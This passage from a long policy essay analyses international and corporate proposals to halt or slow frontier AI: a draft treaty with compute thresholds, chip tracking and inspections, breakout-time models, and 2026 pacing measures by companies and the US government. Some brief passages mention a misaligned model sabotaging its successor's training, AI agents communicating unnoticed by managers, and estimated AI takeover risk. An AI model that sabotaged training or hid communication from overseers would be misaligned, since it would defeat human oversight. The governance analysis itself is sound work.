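None of these cases involved rival great powers giving up a technology that both considered militarily decisive and economically essential, so a claim limited to such technologies is harder to refute. An agreement on frontier AI would require rival powers to give one up, or would have to persuade them that going ahead was more dangerous than falling behind.

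### Where AI is different

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes and could order them to stop. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government that signed an agreement would also have to make its companies comply. AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear energy had hardly any commercial use in 1946. A limit on AI could therefore affect anyone who uses it, unlike a ban on missiles, which takes nothing away from civilians.

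A trained model is also almost free to copy, whereas a thief who steals the design of a missile still has to build it. And AI changes faster than missiles did, when even SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate.

The main feature that makes AI easier to control is the concentrated supply of advanced chips. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology, but that is less true of frontier training now. Ferguson warns that the concentration also makes Taiwan, where TSMC is based, a tempting target for China.

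Control of a scarce input may not last, as Groves found with uranium. In 1944 the American science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

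## What would an international halt require, and could cheating be detected in time?

To halt frontier AI internationally, countries would have to agree on what to forbid, and each would need to be able to detect a secret project in time to respond. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty that would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. They admit that the political will for it does not exist and that many of its numbers are best guesses.

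### The draft treaty

The United States and China would run the agreement and try to bring in every other country. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, such as keeping a register of chips and adjusting the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. Countries that stayed out generally couldn't buy AI chips from members, which would give them a reason to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

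The central rule limits the number of operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an official list |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Illegal |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Moonshot used about four times the limit to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and xAI used roughly 500 times the limit to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the technical body could exempt activities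 such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, would have to be kept in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Those 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all the larger groups. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned.

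The draft would also outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a halt would fail without such restrictions. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

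A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. That is a serious weakness, because those two countries are the most able to cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having both governments run their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the technical body learns, and using the veto would also look suspicious.

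A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain. The other members could then impose sanctions and travel bans. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat these as aggression. A country could act on its own evidence, and the Council would review the action afterwards. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could still attack any superintelligence project it started later.

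Scher and colleagues cite air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. China seems very unlikely to accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre just because a treaty permits it, and the United States seems very unlikely to accept a Chinese one. If either country cheated, the more credible penalty would probably be that the other resumed developing AI.

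A halt that began today would also need more intrusive checks than the draft emphasises. The draft concentrates on preventing new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do this, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which would be much more invasive. OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks unaided.

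### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario that the group presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026).

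In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal also begins with a temporary stop, in which each country declares its compute and the whole world suspends new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under a rule called "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models but lets them keep the weights secret. If one country dislikes what another is doing, they discuss it and may agree to ban it.

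The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop dangerous research and contain what researchers discover by accident, while Plan A would have companies publish their research. Publishing helps each country see what the other is doing, but it also gives any secret project the best known methods. The AI Futures Project opposes releasing model weights because they, too, would help a secret project. In its default forecast, only two months separate AI that beats top experts from superintelligence, so a secret project with a copy of the weights could reach superintelligence very quickly.

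The plan's most unusual idea is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could quickly move to seize the other's data centres, so each would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. This would remove much of the advantage of breaking the agreement, but only if both governments were willing to put some of their most valuable infrastructure within a rival's reach.

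The AI Futures Project calls a complete halt "Plan S" and has some sympathy for it. Its main objection is that treaties can collapse. The START nuclear treaties did so after about thirty years, and the group thinks even a well-designed halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race. A longer halt also gives secret projects more time. The group would prefer Plan S if the deal were stable and if stronger models did little to help safety research early on. Lifland wants governments to hold talks during a pause and would accept either plan as the result. He links to the draft treaty as an example of Plan S.

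Under Plan A, countries would keep building data centres during the deal, so they would have far more compute for a race if the treaty ended early. Larsen thinks this construction makes sense only if scaling up quickly has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the data centres do, and the plan for destroying them would work. The last condition is the hardest to be confident about, because nobody can test the destruction plan in advance.

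### When should a halt end?

Countries may agree to limit AI for different reasons. One government might fear losing control of AI, while another worries about unemployment or a rival's army. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that these differences matter most when someone proposes lifting the limits, because the treaty's members must then decide whether it has achieved its purpose.

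Finke distinguishes between conditions for relaxing a treaty, for example by raising the limit on training compute, and conditions for ending it. He looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its aim.

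He judges possible conditions by four standards, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the ban for ever.
2. Sovereignty: a country that changes its mind has a way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

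If a halt has a fixed end date, everyone can verify when it is over, but the date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Developers who expected the limits to end would also spend the last months preparing to start again. A council of experts could base the end of the halt more closely on the danger. However, governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk is acceptable, and they may refuse to sign a treaty that lets it decide when the halt ends.

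Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. This postpones the hardest argument, which may be useful because governments could sign before agreeing on what "safe" means. The risk is that they still disagree when the period ends. Scher and colleagues are a little more specific about what they want to see, including a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems.

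The two proposals also differ on how much notice a country must give to leave early. Finke would let a country withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built is about four months, and he wants members to be able to respond in time if a country outside the treaty starts building one. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, so that the other members have time to make sure the departing country has given up its chips. A four-month period would make the treaty easier for governments to sign, but if the United States or China left, the others would have little time to prepare.

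### Finding the chips

The simplest check is to count chips as they leave the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls control of the supply "easy", because the few companies and factories that make the chips are all in countries that the United States or China could influence. Inspectors could start at the factories that make processors and the special memory AI chips need, then track the chips through assembly and sale to a registered building. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

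The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100, finding one may be quite difficult. Police and tax authorities can use sales records to find small groups of chips within their own country, but this helps only if the government wants to find them.

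How much a hidden data centre could achieve depends largely on its size. If each H100 chip runs at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 of them could repeat a training run as large as Grok 4's in about two months. A site with 10,000 would take about 19 months, and one with 1,000 would take 16 years. Failing to find quite a few chips would therefore pose little danger, as long as training methods did not improve. If the methods improved threefold a year, then after two years of progress a site with 1,000 chips could match Grok 4 with less than two years of training.

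Critics of Plan A called its chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this and describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, in which neither country has to rely on the other's good intentions. A register of large data centres is less intrusive than many existing rules because it records equipment, not what people do with it. A threshold of 16 chips is more burdensome because it would also cover universities and small companies, and the authorities would have to watch sales for people trying to assemble larger groups of chips.

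### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must also find out whether the owner is using them to train a forbidden model or to serve customers. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than serving a finished model does. Slow enough cables between chips would therefore make it hard to train a large model on them, while still allowing the owner to serve customers. Inspectors could also measure a building's power use and network traffic. The owner would declare what the chips had been used for, and inspectors could repeat some of that work to check the results. Under the draft treaty, chips that inspectors could not adequately check would have to stay switched off.

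Training and use are becoming harder to tell apart. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which is also what it does for customers. And a model that can do AI research is dangerous even if nobody trains it further, so inspectors would need software that checks users' requests and the model's replies for forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for requests about topics such as weapons, but users can disguise them. A company would also have difficulty proving to foreign inspectors that it had scanned everything.

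These checks are more intrusive than counting chips because inspectors could learn much more than whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that this risk is why arms control is rare. At sensitive sites, the draft treaty would allow inspectors to rely more on automated checks and less on physical access. This would make it easier for armed forces to accept, but would also make military data centres the obvious place to cheat.

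Verification would be easier if chips had tamper-resistant devices that reported only whether a chip was being used within the rules, or that let inspectors switch it off remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices that could withstand tampering by a competent government that feared getting caught. In 2025 they saw little sign of progress, so a treaty that took effect soon would need inspectors on site.

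### Checking research

Research is the hardest part to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, including whistleblower schemes, interviews, search warrants and automated code reviews. It cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice that much without registering it, and Scher knows of no way to find every such group of chips.

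Other facts make the task easier. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to find. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Most people obey the law, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

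He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, as well as asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But such methods can be slow. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme until a defector revealed it in 1989, 17 years after the treaty that banned such weapons.

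Known AI companies are easier to monitor. Software could search their code for new training methods and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Inspectors could also check the code of every large training run on registered chips. A secret laboratory could still discover a better method, but it would be unable to use that method in the biggest data centres without revealing it.

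Secret data centres are the largest gap in detecting cheating, and automated AI research would widen it. A secret project now needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. If AI did all the work, the project would need few people beyond those guarding the chips. Governments could try to stop models that can do AI research from spreading, but Scher doubts that companies could protect the weights from a well-resourced state. This is a strong reason to agree on a halt before such models exist. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

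These measures range from whistleblower hotlines, which threaten few people's freedom, to spyware on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, which clearly threaten freedom. Scher warns that governments could use some of them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A country with weak courts might eagerly comply with the treaty for that reason, and the international inspectors would have little power to object.

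### How long does a breakout take?

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance that breaks an agreement and may give the party behind it a decisive lead. To prevent this, the other parties must detect the project and respond before it succeeds. The time they have can shrink even while everyone keeps the agreement, because a pause on training does not by itself stop the growth of compute.

Suppose that when a pause begins, a cheater would need 24 months to repeat the frontier training run in secret, and that the compute available to a cheater doubles every year. Suppose also that inspectors have a 5% chance of finding the project each month.

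| Project begins | Time needed with the compute then available | Chance that inspectors find it before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 24 months | 71% |
| One year later | 12 months | 46% |
| Two years later | 6 months | 26% |
| Three years later | 3 months | 14% |

A cheater who starts a project one year into the pause would finish at the two-year mark, the same time as one who starts immediately, but inspectors would have only half as long to find the later project. If the cheater could keep adding chips during the project, the four times would fall to about 15, 9, 5 and 3 months.

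Better methods would shorten a project much more. If they cut the necessary computation threefold each year, a project begun after one year would take four months, and one begun after two years would take about three weeks. Almost no inspection system could detect a project that short in time, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research as well as compute.

The example is about secret projects, but a government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its registered chips. Everyone would know at once, but the chips would already be in place. A country with 100,000 H100s could then complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months.

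### An agreement with a clock

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled whether cheating could be detected in time. In the model, a leading country and a follower agree to pause development for 36 months while continuing their safety research. The capability gap is how far the follower's best model trails the leader's. Catch-up time is how long a cheating follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level. The response window is how long the leader has to discover the cheating and act, and it equals the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart development.

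The follower starts six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan based both figures on the AI Futures Project's estimates. To match them, he has to assume that the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader.

Each country compares what it would get from four outcomes. In Gan's example, a pause that both sides keep is worth *C* = 2.5, a successful breakout is worth *T* = 3.2, and an open race is worth *R* = 1. Waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6, so a country that discovers cheating in time will restart, and the cheater ends up in a race. Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a cheater, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a cheater escapes detection is e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

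*C* ≥ *T* × e^(−*mw*) + *R* × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

which rearranges to

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

Here *ξ* measures how tempting it is to cheat, and it comes to about 0.38. If the window halves, countries need twice as much monitoring. But monitoring costs money, and no country will pay more for it than it gains by avoiding a race. If each unit of *m* costs *η*, both sides can accept the agreement only while

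*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

This is Gan's main condition. With *η* = 27, the window must be at least 6.9 months. It shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the capability gap does not change. It falls below the minimum at month 18.9. The decline is slower than in the table above mainly because the follower gets much of its progress from copying, which does not speed up as compute grows.

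| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
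| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says some of them are not based on evidence. The cost also leaves out the military risk of letting inspectors in. But the model does show that a government could see no change in the capability gap and still be losing time to respond.

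The condition is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that cheating not benefit a country on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. The condition might be tolerable for a missile treaty, but people who want a halt because a single superintelligence could kill everyone would find it much too weak. To reduce the chance of undetected cheating to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what they would be willing to pay for.

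But Gan may exaggerate what a cheater would gain. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader. Yet even if the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, it would be the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, at about month 40. The breakout would be decisive only if the cheater could use its temporary lead before then, perhaps through cyberattacks.

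Gan's most surprising result is that a more dangerous race can make an agreement harder to keep, if the punishment for cheating is a race that would probably kill the country imposing it. In the simpler games about racing, greater danger had the opposite effect. The example assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80% risk that comes from the rest of his model, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after discovering that the follower had cheated. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so monitoring doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, but both countries would keep the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

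### Keeping the clock from running down

The most direct remedy is to stop compute from growing. The draft treaty lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year and forbids research on better ones. If the compute available to a cheater stayed the same and methods did not improve, a breakout would take as long in the tenth year as in the first. Governments could go further and destroy the chips they have. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they rejected the idea because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

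Plan A would instead build more data centres. Its pause, planned for 2035, is meant to last five years, whereas both countries would keep the agreement for 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Countries would have several years before the pause to develop cheaper monitoring, and Mutually Assured Compute Destruction might deter them from openly abandoning it. But a secret project could also use the better methods that companies would have published by then.

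Inspectors can also set themselves tighter deadlines as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, discovering a breakout after ten months is soon enough at the beginning but too late after the first year. The draft treaty already requires quick responses once somebody raises an alarm, such as opening a suspected site within 24 hours. Noticing something to investigate will probably take much longer, so funding intelligence and whistleblowers may save more time than speeding up procedures.

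Scher and colleagues mention two stronger options for registered chips. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut them down, or manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licences. Either would make an open breakout much harder. But a government might hesitate to give a rival a switch that could also cripple its hospitals and banks, and neither option would affect chips that inspectors had never found.

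Most of these tools need work before anyone signs a treaty. Plan A's agreement begins in 2029. If engineers started on tamper-resistant chips now and needed two to five years, the chips would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031. Factories would then have to mass-produce them or fit the devices to older chips. Governments could begin sooner with measures that need no new technology. Scher and colleagues suggest first stages that include exchanging lists of data centres and giving notice of large training runs. These steps would also let each country check the other's declarations against its own intelligence.

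## How far can companies or one country slow down without a treaty?

Plan A's agreement would begin in 2029, a year after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Until a treaty exists, any slowdown has to come from the companies or a single government, most likely the American one. Both took steps towards restraint in 2026, but most were voluntary and few limited the speed of research.

### June and July: asking for the option

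In February, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the decision by saying that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

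In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, and if each could check that nobody was secretly using the time to jump ahead.

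OpenAI took a different position in its own report, writing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI published its report a day before Anthropic's, although people often treat it as a reply. The two positions are compatible, since companies could design a way of checking one another that governments later made compulsory.

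The US government had chosen a voluntary approach that same week. An executive order of June 2 encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government kept the details of the review process confidential. In September, a group of policy advocates used the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish them.

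The administration intervened more than the order suggested. The export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks, and Nolan reported in July that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures limited customers' access to models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still train new ones.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, whose only request was that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they proposed no speed limit and no date or capability level at which slowing should begin.

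The number of signatories later grew to 1,324, by Willison's count. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The letter drew such broad support partly because its request was modest. It was acceptable both to people who wanted a halt and to those who only wanted working mechanisms for slowing down if needed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added in a comment that laboratories should begin designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

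### September: three steps and four layers

Six weeks later, Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. His two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and a sharp acceleration since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
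2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised to take the first step, the only one it could take by itself. The second step is the one that would slow AI development, and Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He also said that companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

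Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*. In a stag hunt, such statements help by making each company more confident that the others will hold back. But they are easy to make, and a company that intended to keep racing would have had good reason to make the same statement.

The White House responded with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. (On the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

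1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

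Companies in other industries, such as banking, use a similar arrangement. It might well have helped OpenAI, whose managers did not understand the early signs that its agents were communicating. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company could pass every audit and, days later, begin a training run ten times as large as its last. The Accord is therefore a way to manage the race, although it followed a debate about slowing it.

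The AI "constitution" that the companies signed creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

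### November: an outline for a law

On November 30, Amodei set out five elements for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators would have the right to work inside every frontier company. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build later ones. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

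Amodei wanted this law to keep existing liability in place, arguing that obeying the law should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with him on this point.

Anthropic also announced steps of its own. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. After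 it finishes training any model that goes beyond the existing frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps in a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice. This lets one company influence others without a treaty and takes little effort. It probably works better for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report, than for giving up speed. Amodei admits that it also works best for the company in front, whose lead makes everyone else hurry. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into both the race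 to the top and the race to build more powerful AI, and he considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate.

### How the pacing tools work

During a waiting period, a company's researchers have to work with an older AI assistant. How much this slows them depends on how quickly AI is improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then after a 14-day wait their assistant has 92% of the newest model's time horizon. After 60 days it has 68%, after 90 days 57%, and after nine months 18%.

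In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month wait before a new model can be used for AI research. It likes this idea partly because the rule slows progress more when progress is fast, which is when people most need a slowdown. People who think recursive self-improvement is a fantasy can accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow almost nothing. The public would also get to use each model before it was used for AI research, so outsiders might notice its faults first. And a misaligned model would have to wait before it could sabotage the training of its successor.

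Deciding what counts as AI research is difficult. A programmer who asks the new model to repair a data-processing script may be improving next year's model without intending to. Auditors would have to read records of how staff used the model and decide which uses count. Exceptions for safety research are desirable, but companies could dispute which work qualifies.

Caps on compute limit how much of a company's computing power goes into improving AI. The AI Futures Project's version would have companies spend at least 70% of it on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Some of the safety work would also make models more capable, and the group allows another 5% for this. In Larsen and Dean's example, companies now spend 64% of their compute on improving AI, so the share would fall to 10%, a factor of about six. Research would slow by less. In the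 standard economic model of ideas, if total research effort fell by the same factor and λ, the exponent on effort, were 0.5, methods would improve about 2.5 times more slowly.

Since inspectors can rarely tell safety research from capabilities research, the group proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to build a better model would then pay the full cost of an advance that its competitors received free. But companies might keep their most important code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

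A company could still cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data and recording the work as sales to a customer. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. It believes auditors inside the companies could enforce these bans if backed by heavy penalties and whistleblower protections. As a stopgap, the government could set the customers' share at 100%, which amounts to a pause. The group thinks the United States could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, though some measures may need an act of Congress.

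A government could instead require a company to make a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before it may go ahead. In the most demanding version, several outside assessors estimate how likely the company's work is to cause a catastrophe, and the law sets a maximum probability. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety and would have to stop when it caught a model misbehaving. It would also benefit from choosing a safer but less efficient design, which a cap on compute would not reward.

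The AI Futures Project's own example shows how much more risk this would allow than ordinary safety regulation does. The group supposes that AI would have a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly at full speed, which a good American regime could reduce to around 40%. With three frontier companies, that means limiting the risk of takeover to about 1% per company per month. At exactly 1%, the combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months. The group notes that American aviation regulators allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Per hour, the limit for AI would be about 14,000 times as high, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

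Nobody has a reliable method for producing the 1% figure, and companies would press the assessors to lower their estimates. A government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, a practical worry in the United States, where the Pentagon has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By contrast, a cap on compute applies to every company equally, and auditors can count chips without judging anybody's argument.

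In August the group's best guess at the ideal regime was a limit on risk, if the government had time to prepare. By December it argued that safety cases were the wrong way to set the pace for now. Lifland disagrees on this with Amodei, who would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Caps seem the better starting point while risk estimates are so poor, but a constant cap gains most of its time early, when AI is still fairly weak, whereas a waiting period gains more of it later.

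### How much time they would gain

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what Amodei's proposals would achieve.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
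| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The estimate for 60–90 days is generous, as Lifland admits, because it assumes a rule that covers every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's proposal applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a series of small upgrades and use each one immediately. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait stays in force while AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Both estimates are medians of wide distributions and depend on a model of automated research that nobody has been able to test.

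Häggström's total of 84 days for six generations of models was much larger because he added up the six 14-day waits. This assumes that research stops during each wait. In Lifland's model, research continues with the older AI's help, so much of the time is not lost.

The same reasoning explains the last row. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercially he is probably right, since customers can leave in six weeks. But Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits, and the run that starts in January will use what they have learned by then. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay, but even ten times its estimate would be less than a month.

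The six-week wait may still have benefits that these numbers don't measure. Anthropic said it wanted the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if the work is unfinished in January. If the security work prevents a theft of the weights, it matters far more than the days gained. Lifland also values the 14-day rule as practice for a longer wait, because staff will have to work out which uses of a model count as research.

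A whole country could pause for longer than a single company could before rivals caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development. A single company's closest competitors are only a few months behind.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that now includes xAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

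American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to hold back products is a classic example. But the subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, and courts do not infer one merely because companies behave alike. Courts also generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, as the companies behind the July letter did. Anthropic can therefore delay its own model without much legal risk, but the risk would be much greater if it promised OpenAI to delay on the condition that OpenAI did the same.

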